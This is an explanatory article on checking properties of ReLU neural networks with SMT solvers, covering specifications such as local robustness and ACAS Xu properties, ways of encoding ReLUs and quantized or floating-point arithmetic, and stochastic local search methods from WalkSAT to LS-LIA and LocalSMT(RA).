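# Stochastic local search for checking neural network properties with SMT solvers

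## What does it mean to check a network by searching for a counterexample?

Neural network verification is the attempt to establish whether a trained network meets a stated requirement on every input in some set. One approach is to search for a counterexample, an input that violates the requirement. Stochastic local search (SLS) does this by starting from a guess, scoring how close it comes to a solution, changing a small part of it, and repeating, with the changes chosen partly by rule and partly at random. Researchers first developed SLS for formulas over true/false variables and later extended it to formulas over numbers, which is the form that a question about a network takes. If the search succeeds, it produces a concrete input that anyone can run through the network. A failed search leaves the question open, since the requirement may hold or the search may have missed a counterexample.

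### Networks and specifications

A feed-forward network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds constants called biases, and applies an activation function to each sum. The activation function here is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU's phase is active when z is positive and inactive otherwise. A hidden layer with weight matrix W and bias vector b turns a vector a into max(0, Wa + b), entry by entry. The last layer usually omits the ReLU. Training has already fixed W and b, so the only unknown is the input.

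A network small enough to work through by hand has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and two ReLUs:

z1 = x1 + x2

z2 = x1 − x2

y = ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2)

A specification is a claim that every input in a given set produces an output in a given set. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, uses the programmer's names for the two halves: the precondition restricts the input and the postcondition restricts the output. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, write the whole as an implication,

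x ∈ D_in ⇒ f(x) ∈ D_out,

where f is the network, D_in the set of inputs and D_out the set of acceptable outputs. This falls well short of general correctness. Nobody has a mathematical definition of what it is to recognise a cat, as Albarghouthi points out, so nobody can prove that a classifier does it. What one can prove is something narrower about a chosen set of inputs.

Local robustness is the specification that researchers have studied most. Fix an input c, say a photograph that the network labels correctly, and a small radius ε. The precondition admits every x with ‖x − c‖ ≤ ε, a ball around c, and the postcondition requires x to get the same label as c. Albarghouthi's example is a handwritten digit of 28 × 28 pixels, each a number from 0 to 1, where every pixel may shift by up to 0.1. (The "ball" is then really a box in 784 dimensions, since each pixel has its own interval.)

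The precondition of an input-range property gives each input an interval that means something to an engineer, rather than centring on a particular input. The standard examples come from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Its networks take in quantities such as the distance to an intruding aircraft and the speeds of both aircraft, and produce a score for each steering action. The system picks the action with the lowest score. One property, which Albarghouthi takes from 2017 work by Katz and colleagues, covers an intruder that is slow and far away. If the intruder is at least 55,947 feet away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, and the aircraft's own speed is at least 1,145 feet per second, the score for doing nothing must stay below 1,500. This does not by itself guarantee that the system will choose to do nothing, because the property does not bound the other scores.

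For the small network, the precondition is that the input lies in the permitted square. We compare two postconditions, "y is at most 1.5" and "y is at most 2".

### Turning the claim around

A specification covers every input in its set, usually infinitely many, so no amount of testing will confirm it. Its negation is easier to handle, because a single input satisfies it:

there is an x such that x ∈ D_in and f(x) ∉ D_out.

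Any x of this kind is a counterexample. Albarghouthi gives the rule that a formula is true under every assignment exactly when its negation has no satisfying assignment. If the negated specification is satisfiable (sat), the network has a counterexample. If it is unsatisfiable (unsat), the specification holds, at least for the network as the formula describes it. For a robustness claim about digits, the negation contains a nine-way "or", since the network may give the counterexample any of the nine wrong labels.

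The claim "y is at most 1.5" is false. At (1, 1), z1 is 2 and z2 is 0, so y is 2. Counterexamples fill a patch around that corner that covers about 2.3% of the square. The claim "y is at most 2" is true because z1 can never exceed 2, and y subtracts ReLU(z2), which is never negative.

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula over numbers, bit-vectors or other objects has a satisfying assignment. The "theory" is the set of rules those objects obey, and three theories matter for networks. Real arithmetic is exact, with no rounding. Bit-vector arithmetic works on fixed-width strings of bits, as a processor does with integers, and suits quantized networks, whose weights and activations are low-width integers. Most networks run on floating-point arithmetic. According to Manino and colleagues, its 32-bit version is the default in the mainstream machine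 learning libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow, and it introduces a small rounding error after each operation.

The choice of theory can change the answer. The activation function SoftSign, x / (1 + |x|), never decreases over the real numbers, but its computed value can decrease in 32-bit floating point. Manino and colleagues give an example in which the value drops from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994 as the input rises from 15 to roughly 15.000003. Albarghouthi reports that most research of this kind had nevertheless used linear real arithmetic, because machine arithmetic requires more computation from solvers in practice.

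Most SMT solvers are complete, meaning that they can in principle answer both sat and unsat. *Stochastic Local Search for SMT* (Tomasi, 2010) describes the dominant design, which couples a SAT solver with a theory solver. The SAT solver treats each arithmetic constraint as a true/false variable and builds up a truth assignment, drawing consequences and backtracking from dead ends. The theory solver checks whether the constraints can hold together with those truth values. If they can't, it returns a clause that excludes the conflict, and the SAT solver resumes. When no truth assignment remains, the answer is unsat. For "y exceeds 2" on the small network, the phases of the two ReLUs give four cases. With both active, y = 2·x2. With only the first active, y = x1 + x2. With only the second active, y = x2 − x1, which is then negative, and with neither active, y = 0. None of these exceeds 2 inside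 the square, so the four cases together prove that y never exceeds 2 there. A network with 1,000 ReLUs has up to 2^1000 combinations of phases, so the solving time depends heavily on how many the solver can rule out at once.

### The search loop

Local search does without the case analysis. It holds one complete assignment at a time and keeps repairing it. Details vary a great deal between programs, but the skeleton is short:

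1. Give every variable a value, usually at random.
2. If this full assignment satisfies the formula, stop and report sat.
3. Otherwise, score the available moves. A move typically changes one variable. In a true/false formula the score may count the clauses that would still be false; in an arithmetic one it may measure how far a constraint is from holding.
4. Make the move with the best score, except that now and then, by chance or because nothing improves the score, make a random move instead. Go back to step 2.
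5. After a preset number of moves, discard the assignment and restart from step 1. After a preset number of restarts, give up and report "unknown".

A search for an input with y > 1.5 can use y itself as the score, with higher values being better, and change one input by 0.5 at each move. From (0, 0), where y is 0, the best move raises x2 to 0.5, which raises y to 0.5. Two more moves lead to (0.5, 1), where y is exactly 1.5 and the claim still just holds. The fourth move reaches (1, 1), where y is 2, and the search stops with a counterexample. A search that starts at (−1, 0) gets stuck, because both ReLUs are inactive there, y is 0, and every move that stays inside the square leaves y at 0. A region where no available move improves the score is called a plateau, and the search needs random steps or a restart to leave this one. Gradient attacks search for the same counterexamples but choose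 their moves by following the slope of the output with respect to the input.

### Why the loop can answer sat and never unsat

When the loop runs on the true claim, it searches for an input with y > 2. From (0, 0), it climbs to the same corner in the same four moves and reaches y = 2, but no further move increases y. After a random step off the corner, it climbs back. After a restart from another point, it may well end up there again. Someone reading the log after a million moves would see no value above 2 and might reasonably guess that 2 is the maximum, but the log covers only the points the search visited. No step of the loop reasons about all inputs at once, as the one-line proof does, so the loop runs forever unless someone sets a limit.

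When there are finitely many assignments, a program could in principle try them all, but for an image of 784 pixels at 8 bits each, that means 2^6272 images. Local search is not an enumeration, because it can visit the same position more than once, as Tomasi notes. *Incomplete Algorithms* (Kautz, Sabharwal and Selman, 2008) says that local search programs for true/false formulas run to a preset limit and then either produce a solution or report failure, and "they never declare the formula to be unsatisfiable". The usual loop is also not guaranteed to find a solution when one exists. Some local search is designed to be complete, such as the framework in Fang and Ruml's *Complete Local Search for Propositional Satisfiability*, but the number-based methods that matter for networks mostly follow the ordinary, incomplete pattern.

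A sat answer requires no trust in the program that found it. One can confirm that the input meets the precondition, run the network on it once, and check that the output violates the property. For (1, 1), that takes a handful of additions and comparisons. A counterexample that passes this check is valid even if the search used a poor scoring rule or buggy code, provided that the check uses the arithmetic one cares about. To accept an unsat answer, one must either trust the solver or have another program verify a proof, which may be enormous. Complexity theory describes a similar imbalance. Manino and colleagues report that the decision problem is NP-complete for the most popular network architectures and properties. When the answer to a problem in NP is "yes", there is a certificate that a machine can check quickly. Here "yes" means sat, and the counterexample is the certificate. Nobody knows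 of a comparably short certificate for every "no" answer, which here means unsat.

### From WalkSAT to WalkSMT

The loop comes from work on SAT, the satisfiability problem for formulas over true/false variables. Such a formula is normally a list of clauses that must all be true, each an "or" of variables and negated variables. In *A New Method for Solving Hard Satisfiability Problems*, Selman, Levesque and Mitchell (1992) introduced GSAT, which flips whichever variable brings the largest gain in satisfied clauses. They described it as "best viewed as a model-finding procedure", where a model is a satisfying assignment, and suggested recasting some theorem-proving tasks as searches for models. Negating a network's specification and looking for a counterexample is also a search for a model.

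GSAT gets stuck easily. Its successor, WalkSAT, picks a false clause at random and flips one of its variables, so every flip repairs at least that clause. It prefers a flip that breaks no other clause. If there is none, it sometimes takes the flip that breaks the fewest clauses and sometimes a random one. The right amount of randomness differs from formula to formula, and Tomasi describes a variant, Adaptive Novelty+, that adjusts it during the run. The randomness starts at zero, rises when the number of satisfied clauses stops improving, and falls when it improves again.

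Griggio, Sebastiani and Tomasi (2009), in *Stochastic Local Search for SMT*, combined this kind of search with a theory solver for linear arithmetic. Tomasi described the resulting program, WalkSMT, at length the next year, and *Stochastic local search for SMT* (Griggio, Phan and colleagues, 2011) is the conference version. WalkSMT runs WalkSAT on the true/false skeleton of the formula, in which a single variable replaces each arithmetic constraint. When WalkSAT finds an assignment that makes the skeleton true, the theory solver checks whether any numbers satisfy the corresponding constraints. If so, the answer is sat. Otherwise, the theory solver returns a clause that the current assignment violates, and the search uses it to choose the next flip. WalkSMT can report unsat only when simplification before the search exposes a contradiction.

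The early results were mixed. In the 2009 report, Griggio and colleagues compared WalkSMT with MathSAT, a complete solver that used the same theory solver, and gave each 600 seconds per formula. On satisfiable industrial formulas from SMT-LIB, the standard benchmark collection, WalkSMT timed out almost every time unless it stored the clauses it learned from the theory solver. Even with that and other improvements, it remained far behind. MathSAT did better partly because it checked partial assignments early and abandoned hopeless ones, which WalkSMT cannot do because it always holds a full assignment. On random formulas with 20 numeric variables, the two were about level, though Tomasi found MathSAT slightly ahead on the largest. The tests included only satisfiable formulas because WalkSMT always times out on unsatisfiable ones. The industrial formulas came from formal verification, planning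 and optimization, so the comparison is not direct evidence about neural networks.

WalkSMT's local search also changes only truth values. On the small network, it would flip the truth value of a constraint such as z1 > 0 and leave the theory solver to find matching values for x1 and x2. Local search over the numbers themselves came later. *Efficient Local Search for Nonlinear Real Arithmetic* (2023) describes that line of work as recent and traces it to a method for linear integer arithmetic built on the critical move, which changes one numeric variable so that a false clause becomes true. WalkSAT repairs a false clause in the same way, but it only has to flip a true/false variable, whereas a numeric variable has many other values to try.

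## How is a trained network turned into a formula?

Because the weights and biases are constants, each neuron's weighted sum is a linear equation in the values of the previous layer. A solver for linear arithmetic accepts these equations directly, so only the ReLUs need translating. Albarghouthi's general method is to write a small formula for each node and another for each connection between nodes, then join them all with "and". The formula's size grows in proportion to the network's. To his knowledge, Pulina and Tacchella were the first to encode networks as constraints for verification, in 2010.

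In what follows, z is the number that enters a ReLU and a is the number that comes out, so a = max(0, z).

### Four ways to write a ReLU

The plainest encoding uses two inequalities and an "or":

a ≥ 0

a ≥ z

a ≤ 0 or a ≤ z

The inequalities force a to be at least max(0, z), and the "or" forces it to be at most max(0, z), so a must equal max(0, z). This disjunctive form needs no extra variables and no prior knowledge about z. Its drawback is the "or", since a solver may have to work through every combination of phases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that this worst case also occurs in practice.

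SMT solvers also accept an if-then-else operator, written ite, which fits a ReLU on one line:

a = ite(z ≥ 0, z, 0)

Here a is z if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A program can evaluate the ReLU directly in this form, which will matter for local search. A solver that reasons by cases still has to choose a branch, so for it the benefit is mostly notational.

Mixed-integer solvers work with linear inequalities over real and whole-number variables and have no "or" at all. One imitates it with a binary variable b, which is 1 when the ReLU is active and 0 when it is inactive, and with two numbers l and u such that l ≤ z ≤ u. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, use four inequalities:

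a ≥ 0

a ≥ z

a ≤ u·b

a ≤ z − l·(1 − b)

If b is 1, the last line becomes a ≤ z, so a equals z. If b is 0, the line above it becomes a ≤ 0, so a equals 0, and the last line holds automatically. This is usually called the big-M form, after the very large constant M that cruder versions use in place of l and u.

The big-M form needs one binary variable and four inequalities per ReLU, and it requires computing the bounds. Good bounds can eliminate some of these variables and inequalities. If l is at least 0, the ReLU is always active and can be encoded as a = z, and if u is at most 0, it can be encoded as a = 0. Only the remaining ReLUs, which *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) calls unstable, need a binary variable.

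Bounds also affect how closely the solver's first problem matches the network. A mixed-integer solver begins by letting b take any value between 0 and 1, which gives an easy linear problem, and then works back to whole values. The linear problem allows points that the network can't produce. In the small network from the previous section, z1 lies between −2 and 2. At the input (0.5, 0.75), the true value of y is 1.25, but b = 0.8125 allows a1 = 1.625 and hence y = 1.625, a false counterexample to "y is at most 1.5". Tightening l and u rules out some of these points, but not always all of them. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) gives the example ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.5) with both inputs between 0 and 1. At (1, 0), the relaxed big-M form still allows the value 0.25, although the true value is 0.

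Tjeng and colleagues measured how much the bounds affect running time. On a convolutional classifier of handwritten digits, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 0.1, their program averaged 3.5 seconds per image. When they computed the bounds for all valid images instead of only the small neighbourhood around each image, the average rose to 58 seconds, not counting about an hour of one-off preparation.

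Katz and colleagues instead gave the solver a new kind of constraint, ReLU(z, a), which is true exactly when a = max(0, z). Each neuron becomes a pair of variables, a backward-facing one for its connections to the previous layer and a forward-facing one for its connections to the next. Their solver, Reluplex, extends simplex, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities, and lets a pair temporarily violate its ReLU constraint. In their worked example, the solver must find an input between 0 and 1 that produces an output of at least 0.5 in a network whose output always equals its input. Reluplex sets the output to 0.5 and adjusts one forward-facing variable to match. The corresponding backward-facing variable is still 0, so the solver raises it to 0.5 and then adjusts the input to satisfy the linear equations. It finds the solution without splitting on a phase. In their experiments,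 Reluplex split on a ReLU only after five such repairs to it.

Reluplex needs a special-purpose solver because it handles the phases inside the theory solver. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023) argue in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* that this design gives up several of the techniques that let SMT solvers scale, notably learning clauses from conflicts. Their own program, NeuralSAT, gives every ReLU a true/false variable for its phase and uses a SAT-style search to set these variables.

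Marabou began as a re-implementation of Reluplex. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes how it stores a ReLU as one of several kinds of piecewise-linear constraint and adds auxiliary variables before solving. For a ReLU, this amounts to adding a variable s = a − z with s ≥ 0 and a ≥ 0, so that the active phase is s ≤ 0 and the inactive phase is a ≤ 0. This is the disjunctive form again, with the gap between a and z as a variable. Marabou can then choose a phase by changing a bound instead of adding an equation, which by the developers' own measurement cut the simplex engine's running time by more than half.

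### Exact in real arithmetic

Over the real numbers, all four forms encode the ReLU exactly. They allow a pair (z, a) if and only if a = max(0, z), except that the big-M form also requires z to stay within its bounds. A satisfying assignment is therefore a counterexample for the real-valued network, and an unsat answer proves that this network meets the specification.

Linear arithmetic can't exactly express curved activation functions such as the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−z). Albarghouthi encloses the sigmoid curve in boxes, so when z is between 0 and 1, for example, the output may be anything between 0.5 and 0.73. An unsat answer still proves the specification, but a satisfying assignment may use an output that the sigmoid never gives for that input.

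The big-M form is exact only if its bounds are correct. Suppose we set u = 1.5 for z1, whose true maximum is 2. Then neither a1 nor y can exceed 1.5, so the query "y > 1.5" becomes unsatisfiable. The solver would "prove" that y ≤ 1.5, which is false at (1, 1).

With correct bounds, what remains is a search problem. Albarghouthi notes that without the "or" the question would be solvable in polynomial time, so the trouble comes from not knowing the phases. Katz and colleagues compared solvers on eight satisfiable queries about two ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLUs each, with a limit of four hours:

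| Solver | Form of the ReLU | Queries solved | Time per solved query |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVC4, Z3 | if-then-else | 0 each | – |
| Yices | if-then-else | 2 | 1 and 37 seconds |
| MathSAT | if-then-else | 2 | 2,040 and 9,780 seconds |
| Gurobi | big-M | 3 | 1 second |
| Reluplex | dedicated constraint | 8 | 2 to 93 seconds |

Every query had a solution, which the solvers failed to find. Gurobi was quick when it didn't need to split into cases and timed out whenever it did. However, the table doesn't isolate the effect of the encoding, because the SMT solvers also used exact arithmetic, which is much slower than the floating-point arithmetic in Reluplex. All these programs also date from 2017 or earlier.

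### The small network in full

The query "is there an input in the square with y > 1.5?" looks like this in linear real arithmetic, with the disjunctive form for the ReLUs:

−1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1

z1 = x1 + x2

z2 = x1 − x2

a1 ≥ 0, a1 ≥ z1, and (a1 ≤ 0 or a1 ≤ z1)

a2 ≥ 0, a2 ≥ z2, and (a2 ≤ 0 or a2 ≤ z2)

y = a1 − a2

y > 1.5

The formula has seven variables and two "or"s. One satisfying assignment is x1 = 1, x2 = 1, z1 = 2, z2 = 0, a1 = 2, a2 = 0, y = 2. Changing the last line to y > 2 tests "y is at most 2" instead, and makes the formula unsatisfiable.

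### The size of a digit classifier

Consider a modest image classifier with 784 pixels as input, two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs, and 10 outputs, one per digit.

| Layer | Weights | Biases | ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 to 100 | 78,400 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 to 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 to 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 89,400 | 210 | 200 |

If every hidden neuron gets a z and an a, the formula has 1,194 variables: 784 for the inputs, 400 for the hidden layers and 10 for the outputs. It also has 210 linear equations. The disjunctive form adds 400 inequalities and 200 "or"s, while the big-M form adds 800 inequalities and at most 200 binary variables.

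Each of the 89,400 multiplications is by a constant, so the formula stays linear. It is also dense, because each of the 100 equations in the first hidden layer includes all 784 pixels (unless some weights are zero). Changing one pixel therefore affects all 100 equations.

### Writing the specification

For robustness, the precondition gives each pixel an interval. If pixel i has the value c_i in the original image and may change by ε, then

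max(0, c_i − ε) ≤ x_i ≤ min(1, c_i + ε),

where the outer limits keep the pixel within its valid range. The maxima and minima are constants that one works out beforehand, so this adds 1,568 plain inequalities for 784 pixels. It relies on measuring the change pixel by pixel. A limit on the Euclidean distance would bring in squares of the inputs and take the formula out of linear arithmetic.

The negated postcondition is the nine-way "or" over the wrong labels. If the image shows a 3, it reads

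y0 > y3 or y1 > y3 or y2 > y3 or y4 > y3 or … or y9 > y3.

One can cover all nine rival classes in a single formula or pose a separate query for each. With separate queries, a single counterexample disproves robustness, while a proof needs all nine to be unsat. Tjeng and colleagues use a single query that compares the correct score with the maximum of the rival scores. They also discard any rival whose upper bound is no higher than the highest lower bound among the other rivals, since it can't alter the maximum. Their formula uses a strict inequality, so a tie doesn't count as a violation. Ties are rare over the reals, but two scores can easily be equal with low-width integers, so one has to decide whether a tie counts as a violation.

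Input-range specifications vary more in shape. ACAS Xu chooses the action with the lowest of five scores. The negation of "the score for doing nothing is at most 1,500" is a single inequality. The negation of "doing nothing never has the lowest score" is that its score is no higher than each of the other four, which takes four inequalities and no "or". The negation of "doing nothing always has the lowest score" is that at least one of the other four scores is lower, which again needs an "or". A precondition can also contain an "or". In one property that Katz and colleagues tested, the angle to the intruder lies either between 0.7 and π or between −π and −0.7.

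Some specifications need more than one copy of the network, such as the global form of robustness that Katz and colleagues also define. It requires any two inputs within a distance δ of each other to produce similar outputs, so the formula contains two copies of the network with separate inputs. For the digit classifier, this means 400 ReLUs, and the inputs are not confined to a small neighbourhood that would limit the ReLUs' phases. Katz and colleagues could prove this property only for small networks.

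### Own variables, or inputs only?

The full formula above gives every neuron its own variables. *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (Wu, Zeljić and colleagues) does the same in its query, with one variable for the value before each ReLU and another for the value after it. Simplex-based solvers need this form because it turns the network into linear equations plus a list of ReLU constraints. It also lets the solver store bounds for each neuron.

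The alternative is to substitute the neurons away. For the small network this leaves

−1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1

max(0, x1 + x2) − max(0, x1 − x2) > 1.5

and only x1 and x2 are free. The two formulas have the same counterexamples, but they are very different objects for a method that holds a complete assignment at every step. With only the inputs free, every assignment is consistent. Whatever values x1 and x2 take, the program computes everything else, and the only constraints that can fail are those of the specification itself.

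With separate variables, most assignments don't correspond to any run of the network. Suppose every variable must be a multiple of 0.25 within its possible range. For a given input, z1, z2 and y can each take 17 values, and a1 and a2 can each take 9, which makes 397,953 combinations. Exactly one of them matches what the network computes. In the digit classifier, 410 variables have to be consistent with the 784 inputs. Much of the effort in a local search that changes one variable at a time therefore goes into restoring equations that earlier moves broke, as the next section explains.

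Substitution can make the formula much larger. Written out in full, each of the classifier's ten outputs contains 100 second-layer neurons, each of those contains 100 first-layer neurons, and each of those contains 784 products. That comes to about 78.5 million multiplications instead of 89,400. A program avoids this by storing each neuron's expression once and reusing it, as happens when the network is run. Even then, a constraint on one output depends on all 784 pixels through two layers of ReLUs and is no longer linear. One compromise is to remove each z but keep each a, which reduces the number of variables from 1,194 to 994.

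### The same network in four bits

The integers in a quantized network often represent fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of binary digits after the point. SMT solvers rarely support fixed-point arithmetic directly, so one encodes it in bit-vectors, as *Exploring Approximations for Floating-Point Arithmetic using UppSAT* (2017) does.

Take four bits in all, two of them after the point. A number v is then the integer V = 4v, and V runs from −8 to 7, so v runs from −2 to 1.75 in steps of 0.25. An input between −1 and 1 has nine possible values, and the small network has 81 possible inputs. Capital letters stand for the stored integers:

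−4 ≤ X1 ≤ 4 and −4 ≤ X2 ≤ 4

Z1 = X1 + X2

Z2 = X1 − X2

A1 = ite(Z1 ≥ 0, Z1, 0)

A2 = ite(Z2 ≥ 0, Z2, 0)

Y = A1 − A2

Y > 6

This looks like the real-valued formula multiplied by four, but here plus and minus keep only the lowest four bits of the result. The number 1 is 0100 in this format, and 0100 + 0100 is 1000, which as a signed integer is −8, or −2 after dividing by four. So 1 + 1 gives −2, an effect called wrap-around. Some hardware uses saturation instead, which replaces a result that is too large with the largest number available. A wider accumulator, the register that holds a running sum, avoids the problem, and five bits are enough for this network.

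| Input | y, four bits with wrap-around | y, four bits with saturation | y, five bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.75, 1) | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1.75 | 2 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | −1.75 | −2 |
| Inputs of the 81 with y > 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The counts in the last row are easy to confirm. To violate "y is at most 1.5", Y must be at least 7. When both ReLUs are active, Y is 2·X2 and X2 is at most 3, so Y is at most 6. When only the ReLU for Z1 is active, Y is X1 + X2 and X2 is at least X1, so only 3 + 4 and 4 + 4 reach 7. The sum 4 + 4 wraps, which removes the counterexample at (1, 1). The four-bit network does output 0 at that point, so the formula is correct for a device that wraps but wrong for one with a wider accumulator.

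Constants can wrap too. To test "y is at most 2", one might write Y > 8, but 8 doesn't fit into four signed bits, and its bit pattern is read as −8. The constraint becomes Y > −8, which holds for all 81 inputs, so the solver reports counterexamples to a true claim.

The small network's weights are all 1 or −1. Other weights add a rounding step. *Neural Model Checking* (2024) describes the usual method, which is to multiply each weight by 2^f, where f is the number of fractional bits, and drop any remaining fraction. The product of two such integers has 2f fractional bits, so the method then shifts it right by f places. With f = 2, 0.75 × 0.75 becomes 3 × 3 = 9, and shifting 9 right by two places gives 2, which stands for 0.5 rather than the true product, 0.5625. The paper's encoding also replaces multiplication by a constant with shifts and additions. For instance, 3X becomes X shifted left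 by one place, plus X.

The accumulator must also be wide enough to hold each neuron's sum. If the classifier's inputs and weights are signed 8-bit integers, a first-layer neuron adds up 784 products of up to 16,384 each, and a 25-bit accumulator can hold any such sum before the bias is added. Quantization may also change the activation function. According to *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020), quantized networks use ReLU-N, a version of ReLU bounded on both sides, so the encoding has three cases per neuron instead of two.

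Rounding alone can create a counterexample. Sena (2021), in *Automated Verification and Refutation of Quantized Neural Networks*, gives a network with two ReLUs,

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(2·x1 − 3·x2) + ReLU(x1 + 4·x2),

and the requirement that f be at least 2.7 at the input (0.749, 0.498). Over the reals f is 2.745 there. With six fractional bits it is about 2.69, and the requirement fails. Each bit-vector formula is exact for one particular machine, and such formulas can be harder to solve than their real-valued counterparts, which is a matter for the section on quantized networks.

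### One rounding per operation

A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant digits and a movable point, so the gaps between neighbouring numbers are wider for numbers of larger magnitude. SMT-LIB has a theory of floating-point arithmetic. *SMT-Based Model Checking of Industrial Simulink Models* (2022) encodes each addition with that theory's fp.add operator, which takes a rounding mode and two numbers. The usual mode rounds to the nearest representable number and, in a tie, to the one whose last bit is 0.

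Each operation rounds once, so an equation that was a single line in real arithmetic turns into a sequence of steps. If fl(·) stands for rounding, a neuron with two inputs computes

z = fl(fl(fl(w1·x1) + fl(w2·x2)) + bias).

The ReLU adds no rounding error, since it returns either z or 0. Running the digit classifier takes 89,400 rounded multiplications and, counting the biases, 89,400 rounded additions. Hardware that multiplies and adds in one step rounds half as often and needs a different formula.

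A floating-point formula must also specify the order in which a neuron adds its 784 products, because rounding can make the sum depend on that order. In 32-bit floating point, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, so adding 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216 in that order gives 0, while adding the 1 last gives 1. Over the reals, the order doesn't affect the sum. The floating-point formula describes the running program only if the program adds in the same order.

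Linear inequalities can't express rounding exactly, as *Automatic Modular Abstractions for Linear Constraints* (2008) explains, but they can let each result lie anywhere in a small interval around its real value. In 32-bit arithmetic with results of ordinary size, the error of one operation is at most 2^−24 times the size of the result. An unsat answer then covers every possible rounding, but a satisfying assignment may depend on errors that never occur on the machine. Albarghouthi's boxes have the same weakness for the sigmoid.

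## How does local search work on real arithmetic, and why do ReLUs obstruct it?

A numeric variable can take infinitely many values, so local search needs a rule for how far to move it. *Local Search for SMT on Linear Integer Arithmetic* (Cai, Li and Zhang, 2022) proposed such a rule for integers, and later solvers for real numbers build on it.

### Critical moves

The simplest rule is to change a variable by a fixed step, but the right step depends on the formula. Cai and colleagues give the example b − a ≥ 3 and b − a ≤ 5, with both variables starting at 0. The search needs three moves with a step of 1, but never succeeds with a step of 10, because b − a is always a multiple of 10.

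The program LS-LIA computes the step from the constraint it is repairing. Suppose the constraint a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ k is false, and let Δ be the amount by which the left side exceeds k. A critical move changes one variable xᵢ by |Δ/aᵢ|, rounded up to a whole number, in the direction that lowers the sum. This is the smallest change to xᵢ that makes the constraint true. For 2b − a ≤ −3 with both variables at 0, Δ is 3, so the critical moves set a to 3 or b to −2.

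Equations are harder to satisfy. In 5c − d + 3a = 5, with all variables at 0, the search can set c to 1 or d to −5, but changing a alone cannot work because 3 does not divide 5. If no variable in an equation has a critical move, LS-LIA picks one at random and changes it by 1 in the direction that reduces the error.

A critical move always repairs its own constraint, but it may break others that contain the same variable. The program therefore scores each move over the whole formula. Each clause, which here is a single constraint or an "or" of several, has a weight. The cost of an assignment is the total weight of its false clauses, and

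score(move) = cost before − cost after.

A positive score means an improvement, and the program takes the move with the highest positive score it finds. If it finds none, it almost always adds 1 to the weight of every false clause, but with probability 0.0003 it instead subtracts 1 from the weight of every satisfied clause whose weight is above 1. It then picks a false clause at random and makes a critical move in it, even if this increases the total weight of the false clauses. A clause that stays false for a long time gains so much weight that repairing it can have a positive score even if the move breaks several other clauses.

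To choose that forced move, LS-LIA uses a finer measure called the distance score. The distance of a false "≤" constraint is its excess Δ, and a clause's distance is the smallest among its constraints. Cai and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two moves, a = −1 and b = 1, that repair the same clause and so have the same ordinary score. The first also brings another false clause closer to being true, while the second pushes one further away, so their distance scores are 3 and −2. Because computing distances takes time, the program does it only when no move improves the ordinary score. A false equation has distance 1 however large its error, which will matter for networks.

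Formulas often contain true/false variables as well as numbers. LS-LIA alternates between an integer mode, which makes critical moves, and a Boolean mode, which flips true/false variables. It leaves a mode after a run of steps that don't improve on the best assignment found so far, and it allows a longer run when variables of that type make up more of the false clauses. After raising an integer variable, it can't lower that variable for at least three steps.

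LS-LIA did much worse on formulas with true/false variables. On 2,385 integer formulas without them, it solved 2,294, more than any of the four complete solvers compared, the best of which solved 2,242. On 1,842 formulas with them, it solved 912, while the best complete solver solved 1,662. Cai and colleagues suggest that local search is poor at exploiting the relations among such variables. This favours the disjunctive encoding of a ReLU, which has no true/false variables, over encodings that add a phase variable for each neuron.

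### From whole numbers to real numbers

*Local Search For SMT On Linear and Multi-linear Real Arithmetic* (Li and Cai, 2023) adapts the method to real numbers in a program called LocalSMT(RA). "Multi-linear" means that different variables may be multiplied together, but none may be raised to a power.

A strict inequality such as x > 4 has no threshold over the real numbers, because no smallest real number satisfies it. LocalSMT(RA) therefore uses 4 + δ, where δ is 1/256, or smaller if the formula has coefficients above 256. Working with real numbers also gives the search more choice. Every value beyond the threshold repairs the constraint too, and some may repair other clauses or be easier to compute with, so the program considers whole intervals of values for each variable before picking a number.

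An example from Li and Cai shows the steps. The formula has two clauses:

(a − b > 4 or 2a − b ≥ 7 or 2a − c ≤ −5)

(a − c ≥ 2 or a − d ≤ −1)

All four variables start at 0, and both clauses are false. Consider moves of a.

For each false clause, the program first finds the satisfying domain of a, which is the set of all values of a that would make the clause true while the other variables stay fixed. The three constraints in the first clause require a > 4, a ≥ 3.5 and a ≤ −2.5. The clause needs only one of them to hold, so the domain is a ≤ −2.5 or a ≥ 3.5. The domain for the second clause is a ≤ −1 or a ≥ 2.

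The four endpoints divide the number line into five intervals. Within each interval, every value of *a* repairs the same number of false clauses, so Li and Cai call them equi-make intervals.

Next, the program picks up to three candidate values from each interval that repairs at least one clause. These are the threshold, as in an ordinary critical move, the midpoint, if the interval is finite, and the whole number in the interval nearest the threshold. If the interval contains no whole number, the program instead adds the endpoints' numerators together and their denominators together, so between 1/3 and 1/2 it tries 2/5.

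| Interval | False clauses repaired | Candidate values for a |
|---|---|---|
| a ≤ −2.5 | 2 | −2.5, −3 |
| −2.5 < a ≤ −1 | 1 | −1, −1.75, −2 |
| −1 < a < 2 | 0 | none |
| 2 ≤ a < 3.5 | 1 | 2, 2.75, 3 |
| a ≥ 3.5 | 2 | 3.5, 4 |

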